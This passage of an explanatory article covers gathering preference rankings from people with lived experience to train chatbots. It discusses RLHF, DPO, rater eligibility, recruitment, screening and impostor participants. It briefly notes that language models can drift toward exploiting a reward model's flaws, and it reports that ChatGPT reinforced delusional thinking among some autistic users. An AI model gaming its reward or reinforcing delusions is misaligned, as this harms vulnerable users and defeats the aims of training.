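# Collecting Preference Rankings from People with Lived Experience to Train AI Systems

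## What does it mean to rank AI responses from lived experience?

Ranking AI responses from lived experience is a way to gather training data for chatbots. People who have been through a situation read several chatbot replies to someone who is in it now and rank them from best to worst. For instance, a person who has had depression might read five replies to a forum post by a stranger who has stopped answering friends' messages and cannot explain why. The reader might give the top rank to a reply that asks a question before offering any advice and the bottom rank to a list of tips on sleep and exercise, with the other three in between.

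A preference ranking orders two or more options from most to least preferred. Developers collect rankings for many prompts and train language models to write replies more like the highly ranked ones. The people who rank the replies are called raters, labellers or annotators, and the best-known early projects hired them as contractors. Developers who instead recruit people with lived experience of a situation hope they will notice things in a reply that people without that experience would miss.

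### Who counts as having lived experience

Lived experience is knowledge of a condition or situation that comes from having been in it. A psychiatrist can know a great deal about psychosis without having lived experience of it. In *Embedding lived experience expertise in mental health research*, its guidance for grant applicants, the research charity Wellcome leaves it to people to identify themselves as having lived experience. They don't need to have been diagnosed or to have used mental health services, since for some people neither is safe or possible. Wellcome values what carers, relatives and support workers know, but treats it as a separate kind of knowledge.

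The World Health Organization defines the group more widely in *Meaningful engagement of people with lived experience*, including individuals and communities affected by a condition as well as those living with it. So a study of "people with lived experience of psychosis" might include only people who have had psychosis, or it might also include their parents, who may want a chatbot to respond quite differently. NSUN, a user-led mental health network in Britain, warns in *Exploring community the mental health lived experience landscape* (2024) that the term can be so vague that it hides differences in needs and power among the people it covers.

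People with lived experience overlap with the clinicians, crowd workers and general users a developer could also ask. Clinicians are defined by their training, crowd workers by how researchers reach and pay them, typically through an online platform for small tasks, and general users by their use of the product. Any of them may also have lived experience. A nurse who has had depression, talks to a chatbot and fills in paid surveys belongs to all four groups. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, surveyed 335 people with mental health conditions and found 211 of them through Prolific, a crowd-work platform. People with lived experience can also be uncomfortable with the label. In the Mental Health Foundation's *Experts by experience are invaluable in mental health, but how?*, a writer with a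 bipolar diagnosis is partly proud of it but finds it "othering" and worries that it obscures a person's other kinds of expertise.

The data depend on which of these things a study selected for. *Eeyore* (2025) is a language model that imitates a depressed person. To improve it, its developers recruited ten mental health professionals, including senior clinical psychology students, who chatted with the model and at each turn picked which of two replies was more like a real depressed person with the given profile. Their 317 judgements reflect how depression looks to people who treat it. Some of the ten may well have had depression themselves, but the study recruited them as professionals. For *Empathy-R1* (2025), a system that writes long replies to people in distress, 20 members of the general public ranked the replies of competing models, and the researchers used those rankings to evaluate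 the system, not to train it. Both mental health studies collected human preferences, but neither set out to collect them from people who had been ill.

### From a ranking to a trained model

Developers ask for comparisons because comparing responses is easier than writing them. A person who has been depressed may struggle to write the ideal reply to a stranger's post, and could hardly write thousands, but can often tell which of two replies would have helped. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, about qualities such as politeness, tone and safety, for which there is no single correct answer. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm reply both tell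 them to practise and get some rest. The replies differ mostly in manner, which is very hard to write down as a rule but quite easy to recognise.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to change a model's behaviour using such comparisons. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The forum post is the prompt, and the model writes several candidate replies to it, with enough randomness that they differ. The rater then ranks them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, raters saw between four and nine replies at a time. Each ranking is then split into pairs, six for four replies and thirty-six for nine, and each pair records which of two replies the rater preferred for that prompt.

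Developers use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and produces a single score. Training adjusts it until the replies people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over, so the score in effect predicts how much similar raters would favour a reply. The reward model can then score replies that nobody has read. In the last stage, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards replies that score well. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and the language model can otherwise drift towards replies that exploit the reward model's flaws.

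A ranking captures little of the rater's experience. Suppose the person in the example put the list of tips last because a doctor once handed them the same list and sent them away. The data doesn't include that reason. The reward model learns only which text came last, and it may pick up on some other feature that low-ranked replies share, such as bullet points or length. With enough rankings over varied replies, the accidental patterns should disappear, but lived experience still enters the process only as an order of texts unless researchers collect something more.

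*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that uses the same preference pairs without reinforcement learning. It also needs no separate reward model, because the language model in effect serves as its own. Training raises the probability that the model would write the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently has in the wrong order.

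DPO is simpler to run, which suits small teams with small datasets. In *LLUMI* (2026), a project on writing assistance for mental health support, participants in a crowd-sourced survey judged three replies to the same Reddit post on readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. The researchers turned those judgements into 675 pairs and trained on them with DPO. *Eeyore* did the same with its 317 pairs. The rater's task is the same whether a project uses DPO or a reward model, but basic DPO learns only from pairs that people have already judged, while a reward model can also score new replies.

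### Responses, criteria and principles

As well as AI replies, researchers ask people to rank criteria, which are named qualities such as empathy or respect for a patient's autonomy. They also ask people to rank or vote on principles, which are written rules for how a model should behave. All of these can be called "preferences", so a model can be said to have learned from patients' preferences even if no patient read its replies.

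A reward model learns from examples that consist of a prompt, a preferred text and a rejected text. A ranking of responses supplies them directly. A ranking of criteria doesn't, because it contains no texts. Someone who puts empathy above autonomy has given a general view of what good support involves, and somebody still has to look at particular replies and decide which is the more empathic. Two people can agree that empathy comes first and disagree about that. (They can also be wrong about themselves: a person may put autonomy at the top of a list and then prefer, at a bad moment, the reply that tells them what to do.)

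Beikzadeh and colleagues' survey is an example of this. Participants ranked criteria, and the researchers turned some of their answers into personas, which are profiles given to a language model with instructions to answer as that person would. GPT-5 then used the personas to rank the actual replies. The reward models therefore learned from GPT-5's predictions of what each participant would have preferred, and how much they reflect lived experience depends on how accurate those predictions were.

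Rankings of criteria have a more modest use that doesn't require any such guess. If a developer already has separate reward models for empathy and autonomy, the rankings can help the developer decide how much weight to give each. But those reward models had to come from somebody's judgements of responses.

In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, participants wrote criteria for one prompt at a time, describing what a model should do and avoid. Criteria written for a particular prompt leave less to interpretation than the word "empathy" alone, but a person or model must still grade replies against them.

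The distance is greater with principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers then rewrote some statements, such as "Never sexually harass", as full instructions to the AI. They removed others that this kind of training could not act on, such as a demand that the AI keep up with current events. A language model then had to apply the principles, because in constitutional AI, the method this project adapted, a model rather than a human rater compares replies using written rules. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the model's interpretation of a principle in a given case comes from its pretraining data.

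Other exercises used principles without a training step. For CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans spent two weeks in June 2023 ranking and submitting endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public, and OpenAI promised to consider and respond to the results. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It then changed the Spec in places where the two differed.

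These projects sought the views of the general public, but the same gap would exist with a narrower group. A panel of domestic abuse survivors could write excellent principles, but a model trained on those principles would still depend on another model's reading of them. Still, principles can cover situations that a sample of replies leaves out, and people can write them without having to read fifty bad answers to a distressing post.

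A paper may also use the phrase "lived experience" when nobody ranked any responses. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to condense the comments under each Reddit post into a "preferred" reply and to write a poorer one as its opposite. Peers wrote the original comments, but the researchers decided which reply counted as preferred.

### Two traditions

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games and moved on to text, at first mostly for summarising. In 2022 InstructGPT extended it to nearly every kind of request, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. Only a small number of people supplied the judgements that shaped these models. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with it. They screened candidates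 partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgements, and by Coyne's account, those who agreed less than 75% of the time could be rejected. The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to their labellers' preferences and, through their instructions to the labellers, to their own. They did not claim that either was the right source.

Coyne calls this arrangement extension, in which raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, and the designers may overrule them. He contrasts it with evidence, where raters know something that the designers do not, and with authority, where a judgement counts because of whom the rater represents. People with lived experience fit the evidence role best. Developers ask them because of what they know, so a screening test that removed everyone who disagreed with the developers would defeat the purpose. Authority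 is harder to claim for them, at least on Coyne's account, because it requires raters to be a random or representative selection from the whole population. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier suggested that it might be right to give more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

Health research had its own tradition, under names such as "patient and public involvement" and "service-user involvement". The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *Involving experts by experience in knowledge mobilisation* describes it as well established, with a policy from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and published guidance on how to report it. WHO (2023) issued a framework for governments and its own staff in May 2023. Involvement in this sense goes well beyond answering questions. WHO's definition includes transferring power to people, and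 under Wellcome's guidance, people with lived experience set priorities, review recruitment plans and interpret findings. The tradition has also reached software. *Reflecting on lived experience expertise in digital mental health research*, a viewpoint article with contributors from Wellcome, the McPin Foundation and the University of Manchester, argues for involving such people in the design of digital mental health tools.

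It is hard to say exactly when the two traditions met. The 2022 remark about minority labellers was only a suggestion. By 2026, Beikzadeh and colleagues had built a training method around a survey of people with recent mental health conditions, which clearly combined the two traditions, though only partly. Wellcome distinguishes lived experience experts, who help shape a study, from participants, who take part in it, and the 335 people who completed the survey were participants.

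## Do people with lived experience judge differently from other people?

Developers have two reasons to ask people with lived experience to judge chatbot replies. The first is that these people may know things that others don't. Someone who has left a violent partner might see at once that a reply full of helpline numbers is dangerous for a reader whose partner checks her phone. The second reason is that people in their situation will read the chatbot's replies and suffer most if the replies are bad.

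The argument from knowledge and the argument from consequences usually apply to the same people, but not always. A woman who left a violent marriage thirty years ago may know a lot about abuse but never need the chatbot. A man diagnosed with bipolar disorder last week will be affected by what chatbots tell him about it, but he doesn't know much about the illness yet.

Only the argument from knowledge can be tested. Researchers could ask survivors and other people to rank the same replies, then check whose rankings better predicted which replies helped. If the survivors did no better, developers would have no reason to think that survivors knew more, at least about replies of that kind. That result would not affect the argument from consequences, which is about who ought to have a say. Voters, for example, can deserve a say in a decision without being good at predicting its effects.

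Coyne gives more support to the argument from knowledge than to the argument from consequences. He draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's position in society affects what they can know, and argues that outsiders often can't foresee how a decision will harm the people it affects. He concludes that a pool of raters should be varied enough to catch many kinds of harm, even if it doesn't mirror the population. The argument from consequences doesn't clearly fit his scheme, because having more at stake than other people doesn't make raters representative of the public.

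His advice on running a survey still applies to both arguments. If raters are there for their knowledge, a developer should ask about the reply itself, for instance whether it is harmful given what they know. If they are there because they deserve a say, it is better to ask whether the chatbot should be able to write such a reply at all. Disagreement is normal when raters are saying what they think a chatbot should do, but it is a warning sign when they are reporting a fact, because some of them must be wrong.

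The studies described here mostly show that two groups judge differently, which is easier than showing that one of them knows better.

### Raters inside and outside a targeted group

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how people judge abusive language about their own group and about other groups. They asked 828 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, how toxic social media posts would be to the group each post was about. The eight groups were Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group (ingroup raters) and three other people (outgroup raters) rated each post, for a total of about 40,000 ratings.

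The 6,822 posts include 2,520 statements from Toxigen, an existing collection of machine-written remarks about minorities. GPT-4o wrote two short Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile in tone and one harmless. The researchers discarded the poor ones, which left 4,302 posts with context. Raters saw the bare statements first so that the conversations would not affect how they rated them.

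Counting a post as toxic if it scored above 3, the researchers found that ingroup and outgroup raters disagreed about 27.5% of posts. In most of these disagreements, the outgroup raters saw harm where the ingroup raters saw none, especially in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become more sensitive about some of these groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate the harm. For posts about Asian people, outgroup raters more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, they overestimated and missed harm about equally often. A developer with only outgroup ratings therefore couldn't fix them by lowering every score a little, since that would make the ratings of posts about Asian people worse.

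Some of the 27.5% is probably noise, since even two sets of three raters from the same group would disagree about some posts. The study collected only three ingroup ratings per post, so it couldn't measure how often two ingroup sets would disagree. But noise wouldn't explain why the errors lean one way for posts about women and the other way for posts about Asian people, so at least part of the difference is likely to be real.

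To test whether the source of the labels mattered for training, the researchers trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to detect toxic posts. One version learned from ingroup labels, one from outgroup labels and one from the majority label of the two groups combined. They then tested each version on 669 new posts, counting the ingroup label as correct. The model got 64.3% right before this training, 72.3% after training on outgroup labels, 74.9% on combined labels and 75.2% on ingroup labels. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the ten existing systems in the comparison, got 69.7%.

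Training on outgroup labels alone therefore produced about eight of the eleven points of improvement. The difference between pooled and ingroup labels is about two posts out of 669, which could easily be chance. The gap between outgroup and ingroup labels is larger, at about 19 posts, but the test in effect treated the ingroup raters' labels as the correct answers, and a model trained on one group's labels should be better at predicting that group's labels. The result suggests that outgroup raters are an imperfect substitute for ingroup raters, but it can't show that the ingroup raters were right.

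However, it isn't obvious what it would mean for a rater to be wrong here. The question was whether a post would be toxic to a particular group. If Coyne is correct that community standards settle what counts as offensive, then members of the group are the natural people to ask, and everybody else is guessing at their answer. Advice is different because a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts can make that person safer or less safe, whatever any rater thinks of it.

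### Autistic workers and a job coach

In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) looked at less dangerous advice. They asked 11 autistic adults to put questions about their own social difficulties at work to two chatbots, one running on GPT-4 and the other a person posing as a chatbot. Nine participants preferred GPT-4 and wanted to keep using it. They liked being able to ask anything without fear of reprisal and getting help with the unspoken rules that non-autistic colleagues take for granted.

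A counsellor and job coach who specialises in neurodivergent job-seekers also read the answers. She saw value in help that is always available, but she found that GPT-4 made unfounded assumptions and tended to treat the user as if they weren't autistic. She worried that participants would accept advice that could harm them. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) gives the example of a user who asked how to make friends. The chatbot suggested walking up to people and starting to talk, which autistic people are usually not comfortable doing.

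The study is small, with only one coach, and nobody checked whether the advice helped the participants once they were back at work. The participants and the coach may also have disagreed less than it seems, because the participants were choosing which chatbot they would rather talk to, while the coach was judging whether the advice was sound.

She complained that the advice ignored what it is like to be autistic, which is odd because one would expect autistic people to be the first to notice that. Perhaps they knew how an awkward meeting feels, but not which approach would have gone better with their colleagues. Or perhaps they noticed and didn't much mind, since their other options were poor. Many relied on friends and family for this kind of help, although doing so had hurt them in the past. One said that the chatbot was the only thing they trusted because not every company is inclusive.

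Other research suggests that some autistic users do notice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which some participants felt they had to tell the chatbot they were autistic before its advice would apply to them, while others kept quiet for fear that it would stereotype them. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who described themselves as autistic. These users got help from ChatGPT with starting tasks, managing emotions and working out what non-autistic people meant. The researchers also found serious risks, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusional thinking and eroded users' authentic identity.

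Jang and colleagues see their result as part of an old dispute in design for disabled people over whether to give them what they want or what an expert thinks is good for them. We can't settle the case using the argument from knowledge without evidence about what happened to people who took the advice. Under the argument from consequences, the participants' preference counts for something even if the coach was right, because they have to live with the results at work.

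### Replies to people's own accounts

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) had people judge replies about much more serious situations. The researchers first surveyed 180 people who had been through suicidality or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. They excluded anyone still in the situation. They turned each person's answers into a short case description under another name, using GPT-4 to help with the style, and gave it to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Later, 111 of these people read the description based on their own answers and one of the two models' responses to it.

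Most of them (86.5%) agreed with the model's suggestions for what a clinician should do straight away, and 70.6% said its supportive message would have made them feel understood. The share who would have felt understood was lowest for suicidality and self-harm, at 63.9%. People who didn't feel understood often said the message was generic or robotic, and some said a chatbot couldn't understand their situation.

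These results don't show that people with lived experience judge differently, because nobody else rated the same responses. Clinicians, or people who had never been in any of these situations, might have been harsher or kinder. The participants may also have recognised familiar advice. Among those who had sought help before, 86.5% said that the model's suggestions matched what they had done or what professionals had told them. It is also unclear what participants were objecting to when they said that they didn't feel understood. They rated the accuracy of their own case description at only 3.16 out of 5 on average, lower than any of their average scores for the models' responses, so some may already have felt misunderstood by the researchers when they read the chatbot's message.

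Still, the gap between agreeing with the actions and feeling understood suggests that lived experience is hardest to replace in judging whether a message makes someone feel understood. A clinician could check the suggested actions against guidelines without meeting the person, but outsiders can only guess whether the message would have made that person feel understood.

### Patients and the public

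Health economists have argued since at least the 1990s about whom to ask how good life with an illness is. Many health systems compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness usually counts as between 0 and 1. One way to find that number is the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of full health would be as good as a longer time with the illness. If someone thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years with chronic pain, a year with chronic pain counts as 0.7.

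The choice of respondents can decide which treatments look worthwhile. Suppose the public rates life with a certain disability at 0.5 and people who have the disability rate it at 0.8. A cure is then worth 0.5 QALYs a year by the public's rating but only 0.2 by the patients', so the patients' higher rating makes it harder to justify spending money on treating them.

*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) groups the arguments from 82 articles into 16 for asking patients and 19 for asking the public. The main arguments for asking patients are that they are better informed and that a written description of an illness always leaves things out. The arguments for asking the public include that patients have a vested interest in the result and that the public pays for the treatment. Official bodies also disagree. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence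 uses the public's values, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers those of people with the condition.

The point about payment supports the public's case because taxpayers are affected too, although less severely. Other chatbot users could be affected in the same way, since a company that trains a general chatbot on the preferences of people with one condition changes it for everyone.

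Patients and the public sometimes value health states similarly. *Do chronic disease patients value generic health states differently* describes the evidence as conflicting, and some of the conflict may come from researchers comparing different tasks. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates whose values to use from what those people should value. Both patients and other people can value either their own health or a state that researchers describe. According to *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a meta-analysis found that patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical states overall, though patients gave lower values when researchers used the time trade-off. Patients gave higher values than the public when patients valued their own state and the public imagined one.

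A person with depression who ranks chatbot replies to a stranger's post is judging somebody else's situation, which is closer to valuing a hypothetical health state than to valuing their own. If the comparison holds, people with lived experience might rank these replies much as other people would, and the clearest differences would appear when they judge replies to their own accounts. The comparison is loose, though, because a forum post contains many more cues than a short description of a health state, and the raters in *ModelCitizens* disagreed even about posts that strangers might have written.

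### Adaptation

The usual explanation for the higher values that patients give their own health is adaptation, the changes people make as they get used to living with a condition. Helgesson and colleagues found several kinds of adaptation in the literature. People get better at using the abilities they still have. They change their activities, as when a cyclist who loses the use of her legs takes up wheelchair sport, or they change their goals. Some change their idea of what health is. Others become more stoical and let their happiness depend only on what they now think they can achieve.

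One interpretation is that the cyclist, by adapting, has learned a lot about life in a wheelchair that she couldn't have imagined beforehand, and that people who can walk are wrong about it. They tend to picture the shock of losing the use of their legs and forget the ordinary years that follow, or the parts of life that stay the same. Outgroup raters in *ModelCitizens* made a similar error about most groups when they saw more harm than the groups' own members did.

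On the other reading, adaptation means lowering one's expectations. Someone who has stopped hoping for a life without pain may call their present life good because they no longer compare it with anything better. Their answer is sincere, but a health service that relied on it would count their resignation as a success. The cyclist and the stoic might both answer 0.8, and we couldn't tell from the number which kind of adaptation lay behind it. A change of goals is even harder to classify, since people can give up an ambition because they have found something better or because they have lost heart.

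The same doubt applies to judgements of chatbots. A woman whose doctor has dismissed her for years may give a mediocre reply four out of five because it is at least polite. Ranking removes part of this problem, because being generous to every reply raises her scores without changing their order. But her expectations can also change the order. Suppose she puts a reply that encourages her to ask for therapy at the bottom, because she has asked three times and got nowhere. Her ranking reflects valuable knowledge of how the service treats people like her, but it may also be a sign that she has given up on something she needs. A developer who has only the ranking can't tell whether she has given up, and will train the chatbot to stop suggesting therapy either way.

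Jang and colleagues' participants raise a similar question, because they were judging a chatbot against whatever other help they had. *NeuroBridge* (2025), which presents a tool that teaches non-autistic people about autistic communication, notes that most uses of language models to help autistic people communicate encourage them to adapt to dominant social norms. An autistic worker may honestly prefer the chatbot that best teaches her to pass as non-autistic, because her workplace rewards that. Her preference alone cannot settle for other autistic people whether developers should train on it.

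### How far one person's experience reaches

People who have lived with a condition have mostly experienced only their own case of it. In valuation studies, patients usually value only their own state of health, while members of the public value several. Someone who got through depression by going back to work may rank a reply highly for suggesting it, but that advice might be terrible for a reader whose job made them ill.

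Individual raters in *ModelCitizens* varied considerably in their judgments. Suvarna and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, which the researchers call moderate and in line with earlier work on toxic language. They give one figure for each target group and don't say whether it covers ingroup raters alone, so we can't tell from it whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. Members of the same group may still disagree considerably, and the researchers warn that a group's average hides the range of views inside it.

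Some differences between raters could also come from a lack of context. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) gives an example of a sentence that is hard to classify as prejudiced against autistic people until the surrounding sentences reveal that the writer is alluding to the debunked link between vaccines and autism. In *ModelCitizens*, adding conversations around the posts reduced disagreement between ingroup and outgroup raters for posts about Asian and Black people. It increased disagreement for the other six groups, mostly because outgroup raters missed more of the harm that ingroup raters saw. GPT-4o wrote those conversations, half of them to be hostile, so real threads might have a different effect.

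People can also belong to a group without having been in the situation at issue. One post in *ModelCitizens* tells women not to wear the hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. Two-thirds of the Muslim ingroup raters were men. If the researchers assigned raters to posts at random, there was roughly a three in ten chance that the post's three ingroup raters were all men, who would not have known what it is like to wear a hijab.

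## Who should be asked, how are they found, and on what terms?

Researchers who want rankings from people who have had depression or survivors of abuse must decide what experience qualifies someone to take part. Any rule will include some people without the relevant experience and exclude some who have it.

### Who is eligible

Requiring a diagnosis makes eligibility easy to define and sometimes possible to check. It also limits the study to people who saw a doctor and were believed. It would exclude a woman who has been depressed for years and never told anyone, though she may be just the sort of person who confides in a chatbot. She would qualify under Wellcome's approach, which lets people identify themselves, but so would someone who had one bad fortnight and calls it depression. A symptom questionnaire is a compromise that doesn't need a doctor, but it often covers only the past few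 weeks, so a man whose medication works well would score too low to take part.

Researchers also have to choose between people with current experience and people with past experience. Vowels and colleagues excluded anyone who was still in the situation they were studying. This protects people when they are most vulnerable, and those who have come through a crisis know what happened next, such as how things turned out after they took advice to leave a violent partner. However, people who have recovered are judging from outside the crisis. A reply that seems patronising to them now might have been all they could take in at the time. They also had better outcomes than some others in the same situation. For example, even a perfect sample of people who have been suicidal would exclude those who died by suicide.

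Severity matters because mild cases of many conditions outnumber severe ones. A study open to anyone who has had depression will probably hear mostly from people who had it mildly, who may well like a reply that suggests a walk and a regular bedtime. Someone who couldn't get out of bed for a month might find that reply insulting. If participants with mild cases outnumber those with severe ones four to one, their preferences will prevail, and the reward model will learn to favour that reply for everybody. Researchers can reserve places for people who have been in hospital or off work, though they may also be the most likely to drop out of a long task.

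Some people can't rank replies at all, for instance in the late stages of dementia, and researchers must then either accept a carer's answer or go without. A daughter who looks after her father knows which phrases upset him, but she might also prefer a chatbot that tells him to stay indoors because she would worry less. It helps to specify whether she is being asked which reply her father would prefer, which is best for him, or which she would like for herself, because the answers can differ. If researchers label carers' answers as such, a developer can train with and without them and compare the results. Researchers should also be slow to conclude that somebody can't answer. A person who is lost among five long replies may still be able to choose between two short ones read aloud.

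### Where to find them

Online panels such as Prolific are the quickest way to find people. Members have already answered questions about themselves, so researchers can invite only those whose profiles mention a condition. A panel misses people who are offline or too ill to do small tasks for money, and its members are unevenly spread. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited people from Prolific around the world to rate chatbot replies. All 6,584 workers in Africa who met their criteria lived in South Africa. The task also required a laptop or desktop computer, which ruled out anyone with only a phone. Some panel members take so many surveys that they are almost professional respondents, and *Public opinion trends in American society* raises the concern that they differ from other people.

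Clinics can confirm a diagnosis and reach people who would never join a panel, but they miss everyone who hasn't sought treatment or is still on a waiting list. Staff may also invite only the patients they consider well enough, and patients may hesitate to criticise a chatbot if they think their clinic wants to use it.

Charities and support groups can vouch for participants and look after any who find the task upsetting. But they mainly know people who have accepted a label and sought out others who share it. A charity's most active members may also have settled views about treatment, which makes them more suitable when researchers want knowledge than when they want a cross-section.

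Advertising openly on social media reaches people who don't belong to any organisation, but researchers can't tell whom it missed. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, recruited through 15 Instagram accounts, and another 101 accounts shared the invitation. The researchers could not establish how many people had seen it or how respondents differed from non-respondents. Universities can easily recruit their own students, who are suitable raters for a chatbot about exam stress, but few of them will have had a stroke or left a long marriage.

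Researchers can avoid relying on volunteers by using a probability sample, in which they draw names or addresses at random from a list so that everyone on it has a known chance of being invited. This works well for opinions that everybody has. But if a condition affects 5% of people, researchers who wanted 335 raters, as many as Beikzadeh and colleagues had, would need about 6,700 people to answer the screening questions. Lists of household addresses also usually leave out people in hospitals, prisons and hostels.

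All of these routes will miss people who don't speak the survey's language unless someone translates both the questions and the replies. None easily reaches people in crisis, whom a bad reply may harm most. Researchers can ask them a few months later, with the drawbacks of hindsight, or work with a hospital ward that can support them during the task. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* recommends considering several routes at once, because each reaches different people. If researchers record each person's route, they can check whether the clinic's patients and the charity's members rank replies differently.

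### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose researchers looking for raters ask 1,000 panel members whether they have had a certain condition. If 5% have had it and all of them say so, 50 eligible people pass the screening. If only 3% of the other 950 falsely say yes, 28 or 29 ineligible people also pass, and they make up about 36% of everyone who passes.

If *p* is the share of the panel with the condition and *f* is the share of the rest who claim it, the ineligible share of those who pass is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For a given *f*, this share is higher for rarer conditions. When *f* is 3%, about 75% of those who pass are ineligible if the condition affects 1% of the panel, but only 11% if it affects 20%.

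A second check that catches 70% of the false claimants and wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine ones would reduce the ineligible share from 36% to 16%, but the study would lose five of its 50 genuine raters. That may be worthwhile, unless those five are the most severely ill.

The 3% may not all be lying. People misread questions, click the wrong box or describe a liking for tidiness as "a bit of OCD". Profiles also go out of date. Kirk and colleagues restricted their study to people who lived in the country of their birth, but only 88% of their participants did.

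The effect of ineligible raters on the data depends on how they answer. If they rank at random, they weaken the genuine raters' preferences without reversing them. Suppose 80% of genuine raters prefer a reply that asks a question to one that lists tips. If 36% of the sample answers at random, the figure falls to 69%, which is still a clear majority. But if the ineligible raters answer sincerely, as members of the public, they can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of people who have had the condition prefer the question and only 30% of other people do. With the same 36% of ineligible raters, the sample narrowly prefers the list of tips, and the developer ends up with a preference that most people with lived experience don't hold.

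### Impostors

Impostor participants claim an experience they do not have in order to enter a study. Nobody knows how common they are. Comachio, Poulsen and Bamgboje-Ayodele (2025) reviewed 23 studies in which health researchers described how they looked for fraudulent responses. According to *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* (Gray, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), 18 of those studies had found impostors, who made up between 3% and 94% of the sample. This range can't be taken as typical, because researchers are more likely to write about fraud if they have encountered it.

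Two studies show how impostors get through. *Symptom Management Following Radioactive Iodine Treatment in Adults With Thyroid Cancer* describes a study that attracted 29 impostors through Facebook. The staff added a question about where each person had been treated, then stopped recruiting on Facebook. In *Too little, too late*, a study of young adults with migraine, the researchers collected phone numbers to verify and ignored suspicious emails. They still concluded that two of the three people in one focus group were impostors, partly because their introductions didn't match the details they had given earlier.

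Money is the obvious motive for impostors. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Litman found social networks where people swap tips on getting into paid surveys. Many respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries who spoke little English. But some studies with impostors paid nothing, according to NDORMS, an Oxford University medical department whose researchers wrote about impostors in *The BMJ*. It suggests boredom, curiosity or a wish to disrupt the research as other motives. Gray and colleagues mention a study of LGBTQ+ parents in which impostors left offensive comments and complained about the question on gender identity. Raters like these would be worse than random ones, because they might deliberately rank the cruellest reply first.

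Researchers look for signs of fraud, such as a sudden rush of sign-ups at night, several responses from one internet address, or a person who can't name the town they claim to work in. *Flagged for Fraud* divides such signs into red flags, which strongly suggest fraud, and yellow flags, which genuine participants also show. Gray and colleagues suggest holding a short video interview before the main survey, repeating eligibility questions, and paying participants only after checking the data.

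Many of these checks are hardest on the people researchers most want in a lived experience study. A woman hiding from a violent partner has good reasons to keep her camera off and conceal her location. Someone living in a refuge or a hostel may give an address that isn't a private home, which *Flagged for Fraud* lists as a suspicious sign. It also lists unusual pauses, which a stammer, medication or distress could explain. Repeated questions can catch out people with memory problems as well as liars. Someone who is poor may ask early on when the money will arrive because they need it.

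One sensible response is to treat each sign as a reason to look further. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports seven suspected imposters in its first two British focus groups, each identified from several inconsistencies together. An interest in payment, or an unwillingness to use a camera, was not enough to exclude anyone. Gray and colleagues describe a protocol from a study of LGBTQ people, in which members of the group joined the research team or its advisory board and the team tested the screening questions on others. People who have been through a psychiatric admission would know which questions about it a search engine couldn't answer. Still, nobody has shown how well such questions work. *A call for action on imposter participants*, an editorial on child and adolescent mental health research, notes the lack of evidence-based guidelines.

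### AI systems that complete surveys

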